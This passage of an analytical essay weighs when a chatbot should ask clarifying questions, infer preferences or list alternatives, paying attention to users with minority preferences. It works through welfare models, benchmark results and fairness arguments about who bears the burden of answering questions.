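One question is enough for the flagged users in this example. Asking two would add 2 to the total, and guessing the other eight details would add at least 0.8 expected errors, making the total at least 2.8.

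The threshold also depends on c, the cost of a question. Asking one question is better than guessing the majority's taste when m exceeds (c + 0.62)/8, which is about 0.12 when c is 0.3 and 0.33 when c is 2. When c is low, questions can also be worth asking together even if none is worth asking alone. With c at 0.3 and no flag, the expected total cost is 1.80 for guessing, 1.92 for asking one question, and 1.58 for asking two. After one unusual reply, the user is equally likely to belong to either cluster, but a second makes the odds nine to one that she belongs to the minority. A system that considers only the next question could therefore guess when it should ask.

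### Giving more weight to the users who are worst off

Another way to help minority users is to stop maximising the plain average. Park and colleagues also consider a family of welfare functions with a parameter γ for inequality aversion, which is how much extra weight the measure gives to users who are worse off:

$$W(k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\right]$$

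When γ is 0, welfare is the total utility of all users, which ranks policies the same way as the average. Suppose one policy gives two users utilities of 9 and 1, while another gives them 5 and 4. The first policy is better at γ = 0 because its total is higher. At γ = 2, welfare is minus the sum of 1/U, which is −1.11 for the first policy and −0.45 for the second, so the more equal policy is better. As γ approaches 1, the function ranks policies by the product of utilities. As γ approaches infinity, only the worst-off users affect the ranking.

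The function applies to the utility each user ends up with, not the utility she could expect beforehand. A majority user who happens to get a bad answer therefore also counts as badly off. Park and colleagues show that, for the same reason, the system cannot increase welfare by choosing among its answers at random.

Inequality aversion changes the system's guesses as well as the number of questions it asks. A system that maximises average utility follows one cluster's tastes on every remaining detail, but an inequality-averse one may mix the two clusters' tastes. Suppose there are ten details, the clusters are equally large, and the user has chosen the cheap option in both questions asked so far. To maximise the average, the system should choose the cheap option for all eight remaining details. If only the worst outcome counts, the paper's formula gives five cheap options and three expensive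 ones, so a user who turns out to have expensive tastes still gets something she likes.

The best number of questions rises at first as γ increases. More questions leave fewer details for the system to get right by guessing, which reduces the highest utility a user can reach. But they also make the system less likely to follow the wrong cluster and give someone a very bad answer. A moderately inequality-averse measure puts more weight on those bad answers. With 25 details, equal clusters and a noise rate of 0.1, Park and colleagues find that the best number of questions rises from 4 at γ = 2 to 6 at γ = 5.

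The number of questions then falls to 2 at γ = 10, and eventually to zero. With extreme inequality aversion, the system minimizes the chance that a user ends up with zero utility, which happens when every guess is wrong. With ten details there are 1,024 possible patterns of preferences. If the system asks nothing and gives everyone the same answer, only one pattern disagrees with that answer on every detail, and the system can choose the answer so that this pattern is one of the rarest. If it asks one question, it gives one of two answers depending on the reply, and each is wrong on every detail for one pattern, so two patterns end up at zero. With two questions there are four, and with ten questions every user is at zero, because the questions reduce utility by as much as the ten correct details add. Without noise this argument would fail, because only two patterns would exist and one question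 would tell them apart.

When the clusters are equal, the rarest patterns are even mixtures of the two tastes. At very high γ, the best policy therefore avoids a bad outcome for a few people with very rare combinations of preferences, rather than matching each cluster's preferences. Someone mainly concerned about minority users may so prefer a moderate γ, or a measure that compares the two groups directly.

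Answers also become more varied as γ grows, then less varied because a system that asks fewer questions has less information to base different answers on. In the 25-detail example, the entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, is 1.23 at γ = 2, 2.42 at γ = 5 and 1.50 at γ = 10.

### The sushi test

Park and colleagues also tested their ideas on a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two kinds as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree, which chooses each question according to the earlier replies, selected which kinds to ask about. The system then filled in the remaining preferences with the most likely values given the replies. A question now cost only 0.3 of a wrong guess:

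$$U(k, B) = 10 - 0.3k - B$$

The best number of questions was 4 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 5 and 10 at γ = 10. Average utility did not improve until the third question, so here too a system that considered only one question at a time could stop too early. Four questions gave the highest average utility but left substantial inequality between users.

In this test the best number of questions does not fall at high γ, because each question lowers utility only slightly. Asking about all ten kinds lowers each user's utility by 3 and leaves no errors, so every user gets 7. In the original model, asking about everything leaves every user with zero. A guaranteed 7 appeals to an inequality-averse planner as long as some users would get less under a policy with fewer questions. Once γ is so high that only the worst outcome matters, raising it further cannot make the policy with fewer questions better.

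The sushi test supports the claim that the best number of questions depends on inequality aversion, but it is weak evidence that a system should ever ask about everything. Every user likes exactly two kinds, so the tenth preference follows from the other nine, and a perfect predictor could stop after nine questions and give everyone 7.3. A system could also ask nothing and guess that each user likes none of the ten kinds. It would be wrong about exactly two kinds for everyone, so every user would get 8, which is equal and higher than 7. The system in the test evidently did not guess this way, because if it had, ten questions could not have been best.

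Guessing that someone likes no sushi scores well because the measure counts correct yes-or-no predictions and treats a missed favourite as no worse than any other error. That guess would be useless for choosing her dinner. For a real chatbot, U should reflect how useful the answer is to the person. A wrong guess about a traveller's budget may ruin an itinerary, so it should lower U more than a wrong guess about one café, which may not matter.

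### Estimating the value of a question

To apply the rule, a system must estimate what the user might want, how likely each possibility is and how much a mistake would matter. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible replies and how each would change those probabilities. It then asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds a fixed cost per question, and otherwise acts.

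They tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and flight booking. The flight task is closest to the traveller's case. Each user had hidden preferences over eight features, such as price and number of stops. The model saw five of the user's earlier choices, could ask questions, and then predicted which of three new flights the user would choose.

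The value-based method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across the tasks. The alternatives, which the researchers tuned for each task, included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. A confidence cutoff also doesn't account for how much a correct answer is worth. When a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, the value-based method kept asking for several rounds after the confidence-based method had stopped.

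The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In one set of games with Gemini, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a system that never asked would have scored 0, so the method kept asking when it should have stopped. This may be because a model that picks the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high.

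A more worrying possibility for minority users is that the model underestimates how likely their preferences are. Park and colleagues assume that the system knows the true distribution of preferences, but they acknowledge that real systems may have incomplete or biased data. If the data include few people like the traveller, the system could be too confident in its usual guess. In the worked example, a system that put m at 0.15 for a flagged user instead of the correct 0.47 would not ask, and would lose about 2.1 units per flagged user.

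Tang and colleagues use minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities. For a fact that may or may not hold, they find the plan whose worse outcome across the two cases is least bad, then measure how far that plan could still fall short of the best one. This protects a user with rare preferences from a system that assigns users like her a very low probability. But a system that used this method to decide when to ask would also ask about very unlikely preferences, because the method ignores how unlikely they are.

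The value of a question also depends on what the system already knows. In Tang and colleagues' task about scheduling shared rides, one vehicle's early return time mattered a lot to a planner who knew only the official records (a regret of 0.353) but very little to one who had learned all the other missing facts (0.007). A limit on ride length had no value by itself but a regret of 0.141 once the planner knew the other facts. A system therefore can't rank its questions once at the start and work down the list.

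Current models are not good at finding the facts that matter. Tang and colleagues gave four of them 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person knew facts that were missing from the records. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, compared with 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that did not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, but in only 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. The missing facts in these tasks were about operations, and it may be even harder to tell which details matter when they concern personal taste.

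The cost of asking is also hard to estimate. Park and colleagues assume it is the same for every user, which they recognise is unrealistic. When one person oversees several AI agents, answering one agent's question also leaves her less attention for the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that whether one agent should ask then depends on the other agents' tasks as well as its own uncertainty.

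The expected gain from asking is smaller if the user can easily correct a bad guess. In 22 of their tasks, Tang and colleagues had people, rather than a simulation, hold the missing facts. The AI planner's first plan was impossible to carry out in 32.9% of sessions. This fell to 7.6% after the planner could revise rejected plans. But when people replied to a wrong plan, they left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time. This may be partly because the researchers had told them to answer only questions about specific objects. People in these tasks could reject a plan before anyone carried it out, but the traveller may notice a mistake only during the trip, so the chatbot has more reason to ask her first.

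## The case for inferring preferences or giving several answers instead

A chatbot that asked about everything it was unsure of would ask many questions. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three language models examine 3,580 requests from datasets used to test chatbots. All three judged that 1,881 of the requests needed more context, and they agreed on an average of about nine important follow-up questions for each. People who checked a sample of the questions thought roughly three-quarters were important.

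Users leave out such details to save time or because they aren't sure what they need, according to Malaviya and colleagues. Someone who didn't bother to include her budget in a request may not want to type it in reply to a question either. Her past conversations may already show what she can afford, and if the chatbot guesses wrong, she can correct it. On this view, the chatbot should infer what it can, answer at once, and offer alternatives where it is unsure.

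A user can easily correct a wrong guess only if she notices it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had chatbots summarise texts for simulated users, each with three unstated preferences about the summary. In one version, the users only answered the chatbot's questions. In another, they also saw a draft each time and could comment on it instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini satisfied all three preferences for 64–80% of the texts without drafts and 98–100% with them, without needing many more turns.

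However, the simulated users had a written list of preferences and could check each draft against it. The traveller has no such list for checking her itinerary, and Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real users would be as attentive.

### Inferring preferences from past conversations

People reveal preferences while asking for help with something else. An email that someone asks a chatbot to polish may mention what she likes to eat. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use such hints, drawing on long conversation histories for 1,000 simulated users. In the multiple-choice version, a model reads a user's history and a new request, then picks the reply that fits this user from four sensible ones. The leading models tested, all from OpenAI, chose correctly 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

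The models seem to have had more trouble interpreting the hints than finding them. When the researchers cut each history to a quarter of its length by removing irrelevant conversations, accuracy did not improve significantly.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to keep notes on each user. The model reads the user's history in chunks and rewrites its notes after each one, without knowing what the user will ask later. The notes can't exceed 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The model then answers the new request from the notes alone and earns a reward if the answer fits the user. Training raised its accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat, a much larger model. The user can read and correct the notes, which would presumably take less effort than answering questions in every conversation.

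A chatbot can look personalised without having learned anything about the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about her. A second model still judged its answers to be better personalised than ordinary ones. A model can also look personalised by relying on stereotypes. For example, it may guess correctly that a user who writes formally wants formal answers.

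Their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, is designed to make both shortcuts useless. Each simulated user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic or dry, and the benchmark links styles to preferences at random:

$$\mathbf{p}_u = C\,\mathbf{a}_u$$

Here a_u records the user's writing traits, p_u records which features she likes or dislikes in an answer and how strongly, and C is the random link between them. Enthusiastic writers may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in the next. An answer gains points for features the user likes and loses points for those she dislikes. Since she is equally likely to like or dislike a given feature, a chatbot that ignores her scores zero on average, however biased the judge is.

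The most successful method was routing. A classifier reads the user's earlier prompts and predicts which feature of an answer matters most to her, and whether she likes or dislikes it. The system then gives the chatbot a matching instruction, such as "be persuasive". With two earlier prompts per user and Qwen-3.5-27B as the chatbot, personalised answers beat ordinary ones in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The share was 69% with four earlier prompts, and 74% when the chatbot was given the user's true main preference. Even a short history can therefore be enough to infer a good part of what the user could have said outright.

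This is less encouraging for minority users than it first appears. The link between style and preference is random but the same for every user within a run, and the classifier learns it from up to 4,000 other users. The main experiments include nobody who writes like the other enthusiastic users but wants the opposite kind of answer. The classifier also needs many examples. The share of wins fell from 64% to 55% when it had 500 training users instead of 4,000. A small group with its own link between style and preference would supply few examples of it.

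Asking does not always uncover preferences either. In another part of their benchmark, Tsaknakis and colleagues let chatbots ask simulated users up to ten questions before answering a request. In one case, a user who wanted restaurants in Mumbai avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini learned that the user avoided spicy food with its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B asked four questions about topics such as regional dishes and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions. When users had three hidden preferences, the chatbots satisfied all of them about 90% of the time in medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time in shopping.

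The models, which were small and are now dated, most often erred by ignoring a preference they had already identified or applying only part of it. Even so, a chatbot may correctly infer that a traveller is short of money and still give her an expensive plan, and it could make the same mistake after asking her.

### Why inference fails users with rare preferences

A rare preference takes more hints to establish because they have to outweigh what the system already expects. In the earlier example with two plans, the chatbot should switch to the cheap plan once the probability that the traveller watches her costs exceeds one third. Suppose that people who watch their costs are three times as likely as others to have asked about discount supermarkets. If 20% of users watch their costs, one such hint raises the probability to 43%, which is enough. If only 5% do, one hint raises it to 14% and a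 second, independent one to 32%, so the chatbot needs a third. Until then, it is right to offer the expensive plan given what it knows, but a user who watches her costs keeps getting a plan that doesn't suit her, when one reply stating her budget would be enough.

Models also rely on stereotypes. Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated users some preferences that fit the stereotype for their background, some that contradicted it and some that were neutral. Models identified 48.9% of the stereotypical preferences, 41.6% of the neutral ones and 33.0% of those that contradicted the stereotype. The conversations contained hints about all three kinds, so the models probably gave too much weight to the stereotypes. A preference that contradicts a stereotype isn't always rare, and one that would be surprising in a retired engineer may be common among people in general. But the result suggests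 that inference works worst for users who differ from others with similar backgrounds, and a good flag would identify many of these users.

The models did even worse, at 17.5%, when they had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's own. If the traveller had once asked about luxury hotels for her employer, a chatbot might conclude that she likes them herself.

Users may not be able to correct a model's assumptions about them just by saying who they are. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested whether models infer a user's demographic group from stereotypical topics of conversation, by examining both the models' internal representations and their answers. For some groups, the inference persisted even when the user had identified with a different group at the start. If a chatbot behaves this way, the users it misjudges may have to correct it repeatedly.

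Without any hints, a chatbot gives its default answer, which may also suit some people's circumstances better than others'. Malaviya and colleagues generated GPT-4o's default answers to up to 1,000 requests for each of several characteristics, such as income and age. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different groups, such as low-, middle- and high-income users. The ratings were higher for people in Western cultures, those with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They were also higher for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts.

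The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak because it rests mainly on one model's ratings of another. When the researchers compared those ratings with people's on 25 requests per characteristic, the correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, the characteristic closest to the traveller's case. Malaviya and colleagues say the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and models. The result also concerns social groups rather than rare preferences, so it bears more directly on underrepresented users than on minority users. Retraining the reward model might improve the default, but a single default would still fit some people badly.

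### When people accept inferences about themselves

Inference saves the user effort, but she may not want the chatbot to draw conclusions about her. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* that a chatbot may infer a user's income when she asks about holiday plans. They built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own conversations. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. Participants chose half of these because they stood out, and the tool chose the rest as the most sensitive.

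Most participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. One participant agreed that the tool was right about how she plans but could not see why a chatbot would need that information. Another objected to an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity because it felt like a violation in the current political climate.

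Participants found some inferences uncomfortable because they were wrong. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. It also treated another participant's single request as a lasting habit. Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences low on both accuracy and comfort. Such errors may be more common for users with rare preferences, given how models handle preferences that contradict stereotypes, although the study did not compare types of user.

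Acceptance also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on the user's behalf. A traveller might be glad that a chatbot noticed her tight budget but not want a booking site to know about it.

The sample was small, and the participants were familiar with AI and willing to upload their conversations, so other people may be less comfortable. Monteiro and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they would rather have answered a question. Asking has one clear advantage for privacy because the user can decline to reply, whereas she may never learn that a chatbot has inferred her income.

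### Listing several answers in one response

A chatbot can give several answers to a request instead of asking what the user meant or inferring it. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", it should give one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The user can then pick the one she meant without another turn of conversation.

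The training data contain ambiguous requests with several valid answers and clear requests with one. The model writes 16 responses to each request, and each response earns a reward that depends on the kind of request:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{\text{total match score}}{\text{number of valid answers}} \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{\text{total match score}}{\text{number of answers listed}}$$

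The scoring is meant to teach the model to list alternatives when a request is ambiguous and to give a single answer otherwise. Each answer the model lists can match at most one valid answer. For database queries, the match score is 1 if both return the same result and 0 otherwise. For ordinary text, it measures how many words overlap. If an ambiguous request has two valid answers and the model finds one of them, it earns 0.5 for coverage, however many wrong answers it also lists. If a request is clear and the model lists the right answer with two others, it earns a third of a point for precision.

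Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B this way and compared it with the original model, which was given written instructions to list interpretations. The table shows the results on ambiguous requests, with the original model's figure first.

| Dataset | Valid answers covered | Requests with every valid answer covered | Listed answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA (questions about a passage) | 62% → 78% | 46% → 61% | 43% → 54% |
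| Ambrosia (database queries) | 23% → 82% | 4% → 74% | 31% → 78% |
| AmbiQT (database queries, not used in training) | 21% → 67% | 9% → 49% | 27% → 58% |

Coverage improved on all three datasets, including the one the model had not trained on. In a separate check on 60 ambiguous requests, people judged that about nine in ten of the listed interpretations matched the answers beside them, so users could probably tell the options apart.

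The model was less successful at giving one answer to a clear request. For clear requests, the share of listed answers that were valid rose from 19% to 75% on Ambrosia but stayed at 41% on Abg-CoQA, so users with a clear question would often have to read past answers they did not need. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety matters, extra interpretations are better than silently choosing a wrong one. For everyday requests, whether they are better depends on how burdensome the extra reading is, which the paper did not measure.

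Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on it. Their system can guess, list several answers or ask, and it earns

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the final answer}$$

with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. The developer sets α and β to suit the situation. A long list is especially awkward on a small screen or when a voice assistant reads it aloud, and a driver may prefer a question. At 0.7 points per word, 40 extra words cost 28 points, which is more than the highest price for a question in these experiments (20 points).

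Listing several answers also improved accuracy less than asking did. With an untrained Gemma 2 9B and ambiguous questions about financial documents, a simulated user's accuracy was 52 when the model answered directly, 55 when it listed several answers and 63 when it asked first. For clear questions, accuracy fell from 72 when the model answered directly to 69 when it asked first and 63 when it listed several answers.

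Models do not reliably account for the effort of reading unless they are trained to. Gemini 3 Flash listed several answers 67% of the time when the penalty was 0.1 points per word and 58% of the time when it was 5. After Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with varying penalties, it listed several answers 29% of the time at 0.1 points per word and 9% of the time at 5.

### Several answers for a flagged user

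If a flagged user's request is clear, the list of answers has to cover different preferences instead of different meanings. These experiments did not test that kind of list. It works well if the user's preferences are unusual but predictable.

In the earlier worked example with ten details, guessing for a flagged user led to an average loss of 4.76 and asking one question led to 2.62, where each wrong detail counts as a loss of 1. Suppose the chatbot instead offers her two complete itineraries, one following the majority's taste and one following the minority's. Whichever group she belongs to, one itinerary will suit her in all but one detail on average. Offering both is therefore better than asking if reading the second itinerary and choosing between them adds a loss of less than 1.62. For an unflagged user, guessing leads to an average loss of only 1.19, so a second itinerary is worth offering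 only if the extra reading and choosing add less than 0.19. A flag could help a system decide when to list alternatives as well as when to ask.

The list helps much less if the user fits neither group. If each of her ten preferences is equally likely to match either itinerary, even the better of the two gets about 3.8 details wrong on average. Adding more itineraries would not easily solve this, because ten yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 combinations. Saparina and Lapata set their limit at five because most ambiguous requests in existing datasets have five or fewer interpretations, and they suggest asking may be more suitable for requests with more.

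A list can also leave out a preference because nobody in the training data expressed it. Saparina and Lapata's reward, like Zhang and colleagues' training scheme, gives no credit for an answer that no annotator recorded. If the traveller needs step-free routes and the chatbot's answers differ only in price, she will get a cheap itinerary and an expensive one, neither of which she can use. An open question, such as whether there is anything she needs to avoid, would let her say that she needs step-free routes.

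## The case against giving underrepresented users the extra work

The traveller who needs step-free routes would have to answer such a question before she got a usable itinerary, while most travellers would get one straight away. If she belongs to a group that supplied little of the preference data, the question adds to a disadvantage she already has. The argument against asking her has four premises:

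1. Flags fall more often on people whom the preference data left out.
2. Each question costs those people time, effort or disclosure.
3. The gap in the data was the developer's doing.
4. Whoever causes such a gap should bear the cost of closing it.

The developer should therefore improve the reward model at its own expense, and chatbots should limit how much work underrepresented users must do to explain their preferences. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) makes a similar argument about speech recognition, calling the extra effort some speakers make an unequal tax.

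### Whether flags fall on the people the data left out

The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a flag. A flag is supposed to mark minority users, while the argument is about underrepresented users. In its review of earlier research, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) lists Black and LGBTQ+ users among those whom language models serve badly, along with people who hold minority opinions, such as climate change deniers. A flag might mark people from either group, but it is much easier to argue that developers owe Black and LGBTQ+ users something for having left them out.

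A user's social group may also be a weak predictor of her preferences. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B predicted which of two answers people in the PRISM dataset preferred. It was right 52.0% of the time with no information about the person, 53.0% with demographic details and 56.2% with some of the person's past choices. Flagging users by their past choices might therefore affect social groups fairly evenly, whereas flagging them by dialect or country would not.

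Suppose the flag does mark one group more often than others. In the earlier worked example, it marked 80 of 100 minority users and 90 of 900 majority users. Say 180 of those 900 belong to an underrepresented group, and the flag marks 30% of them but 5% of the other 720. That is 54 people in the underrepresented group and 36 others, so a fifth of the majority users receive 60% of the unnecessary questions. The argument is strongest for these 54 people, because they want what most users want and gain nothing from answering the question.

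### What each group pays and what it gets

Flagged minority users also have to answer a question, but they get a much better response in return. In the worked example, if the chatbot asks no question, it gets nine of the ten details right on average for a majority user and one for a minority user. Any user who answers a question has an average utility of 7.38, counting the question as one wrong detail, as long as the chatbot follows her reply.

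If the chatbot asks only flagged users, 80% of minority users answer a question and the other 20% get the usual guess. Average utility is 0.8 × 7.38 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.10 for minority users and 0.1 × 7.38 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.84 for majority users.

| Policy | Questions per minority user | Questions per majority user | Minority utility | Majority utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 8.20 |
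| Ask flagged users | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.10 | 8.84 | 8.56 |
| Ask everyone | 1 | 1 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

The two groups carry equal burdens if the system asks everyone or nobody, but they do equally well only if it asks everyone. Users do best on average when the system asks only flagged users, but minority users then answer eight times as many questions per person as majority users.

Spreading the questions equally can leave minority users much worse off. Asking flagged users takes 170 questions per 1,000 users. If the chatbot instead asked 170 users chosen at random, everyone would have the same chance of being asked, but the average minority user's utility would fall from 6.10 to 2.08. She would answer 0.63 fewer questions on average but get a much worse itinerary.

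Asking everyone helps minority users more than asking only flagged users, because it reaches the 20% of minority users whom the flag misses. Per 1,000 users, asking only flagged users gains the minority 510 units in total compared with asking no one, and loses the majority 146. Asking everyone else as well gains the minority another 128 units but loses the majority another 1,312. Someone who prefers asking everyone would have to value a unit for a minority user about ten times as highly as a unit for a majority user.

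Asking everyone also leaves many users with a bad answer. One user in ten gives an atypical reply, and the chatbot then follows the wrong group's taste and gets most details wrong. That is 100 users in 1,000, the same number as when the chatbot asks nobody, although they now make up the same share of each group. Asking only flagged users leaves about 37 with a bad answer, including 20 the flag missed and 17 who gave atypical replies. Asking everyone does avoid singling anyone out, an advantage these numbers don't measure.

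These figures rest on Park and colleagues' assumption that a question is equally burdensome for everyone. It may well be more burdensome for some underrepresented users, such as those writing in a second language. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, cite research in which non-native speakers preferred a voice assistant to allow longer pauses, which native speakers found disruptive. If a question reduced minority users' utility by 2 units instead of 1, their average utility under the flagged policy would be 5.30, still far above the 1 they get without questions. They would be better off with the usual guess only if a question reduced their utility by more than 7.38 units.

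The number of questions is also an imperfect measure of burden. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations with an AI agent. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with more questions to be more tiring only 62.5% of the time. When both conversations had the same number of questions, annotators tended to find the one with less valuable questions more tiring. If users react the same way, the eight-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference in burden, because the question is valuable to minority users and useless to majority users flagged by mistake.

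### What speech recognition shows about unequal work

A brief search found no published measurements of how the work of answering clarifying questions is divided among different groups of users, though some may exist. The closest evidence about unequal work comes from speech recognition. Liang and Wassink cite tests in which systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. They attribute the difference mainly to training data that was largely standard American English.

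Researchers surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, all of whom described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects. When a system failed to understand them, 82.8% repeated what they had said and 26.5% imitated the assistant's way of speaking. The questionnaire used outside Atlanta listed other strategies in more detail. Of the 129 people who answered it, 72.9% spoke louder, 71.3% slowed down and 59.7% changed their words.

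Some participants described this as more than an inconvenience. One put on a "white voice" for Siri, and another felt inadequate speaking their own first language. About half the participants (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology when it failed, including 20 of the 25 people in Tucson, most of whom were Native American.

The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also have to repeat themselves sometimes. It therefore shows that its respondents do a lot of work, but not how much more they do than other people. Recruiting through flyers, advertisements and word of mouth may also have attracted people with bad experiences. The differences in error rates still make it likely that the work is unequal. Wenzel and Kaufman's study cannot confirm this either, since they chose their 16 participants partly because voice assistants had failed them before.

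Developers trained both chatbots and speech recognisers on data that contained little from some groups, and members of those groups have to do more to get the same service. But the work in the survey comes after a wrong guess, when the recogniser mishears a command and the speaker has to notice the mistake and try again. The survey is therefore evidence about the burden of bad guesses at least as much as about the burden of questions. If a chatbot never asked minority users anything, they would have to do this kind of work whenever they wanted a better answer.

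A speaker usually finds out at once that the assistant has misheard her, but a bad itinerary is harder to spot. Repeating a command mostly helps with that command, while one reply about a traveler's budget could improve the whole itinerary and later ones too.

The emotional effects may carry over more directly. Many of the speakers blamed themselves even though they knew the systems had not been designed for people like them. A user who gets questions that her friends do not get might also conclude that she asked badly. Wenzel and Kaufman recommend that voice assistants direct blame away from the user, citing a study in which people found assistants more likeable, and better at recovering from errors, when the assistants took the blame and apologised. A chatbot could say that it lacks information about her preferences, without suggesting that her request was unclear.

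### How much of the gap is the developer's doing

Developers decide whom to recruit as annotators, how to combine their judgements and whether to fit a single reward for everybody. Recruitment explains why some social groups are underrepresented, but some preferences would be rare even in a perfectly representative sample. In the first itinerary example, the thrifty travellers supplied 20% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward still reversed their preference. If they also made up 20% of the population, wider recruitment would not have changed that result.

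However, the developer also chooses to pool everyone's preferences into one reward. If another method would have served minority users better with the same data, the developer is partly responsible for them too. It is much less responsible for a user whose preference no reasonable dataset would have predicted.

The fourth premise rests on the familiar principle that those who cause a harm should put it right. Developers also tend to have more money than their users and profit from the system. But developers can't take over all of the extra work. They can pay people to show what thrifty travellers like, but they still have to find out whether a particular traveller is thrifty.

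Even if a developer has a duty to close the gap, that also doesn't imply that the chatbot should avoid asking minority users questions until the gap is closed. In the worked example, their utility is 6.10 if it asks and 1 if it doesn't, so without the questions they would still bear the burden of the gap, through worse answers.

A more persuasive version of the argument is that developers have less reason to improve a poor reward model if users make up for its flaws by doing the extra work of answering questions. This is a good reason for developers to record how many questions each group answers and to treat a large difference as a fault to correct, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a question from someone who would benefit from it today.

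### Repairing the reward model

Better guesses would reduce the need for questions. PAFO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, tries to improve predictions for minority users without making them worse for anyone else. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. The model receives a learned representation of each user, along with some of the user's earlier choices.
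2. They continue training a copy on minority users' comparisons alone, which produces a specialist. If there are several minority groups, each gets its own specialist.
3. They train one final model, starting from a specialist, to reproduce the lead in reward that the first model gives on majority users' comparisons and that the specialists give on minority users' comparisons. The final model also keeps learning from the users' actual choices.

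The method requires information about who belongs to the minority only during training. Zhao and colleagues tested it on two sets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, 15% of the users were in the minority. In DSP, each user preferred one of five answer styles, and the minority was made up of the users who preferred the three least common styles, with 5% of all users preferring each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model predicted correctly.

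| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Personalised | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Personalised, with extra weight on minority data | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

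The standard model did worse than random guessing for the minority in DSP, as we would expect if pooling had reversed their preferences. PAFO did much better for the minority and almost no worse for the majority. In Personal-LLM, PAFO roughly halved the gap between the groups, from 31 percentage points to 16. For the simulated user who likes job-hunting advice in verse, the personalised model scored a verse answer 3.77 lower than a plain one, which corresponds to a 2% chance that she would choose it. PAFO scored the verse answer 0.66 higher than the plain one, which corresponds to a 66% chance.

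Most of the improvement came from personalisation, before the steps aimed at fairness. In Personal-LLM, personalisation accounts for 13.7 of the 18.3 points that minority users gained. The other 4.6 points amount to 14 more correct predictions out of 300, from 15 simulated users, so some of that gain may be chance. Giving minority data more weight did nearly as well there, with five fewer correct predictions than PAFO. DSP had more minority users and gives somewhat better evidence for PAFO, since giving minority data more weight improved minority accuracy only at some cost to the majority.

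The test was also fairly easy, because each comparison in Personal-LLM paired a user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite. A chatbot often has to choose between answers that are closer in quality.

The specialist was by far the best model for minority users, so a chatbot could use it for flagged users instead of asking them the clarifying question. But on the Personal-LLM figures, this would beat PAFO only if at least 59% of flagged users really belonged to the minority. In the worked example 47% do, so the specialist's errors on wrongly flagged majority users would outweigh its benefits.

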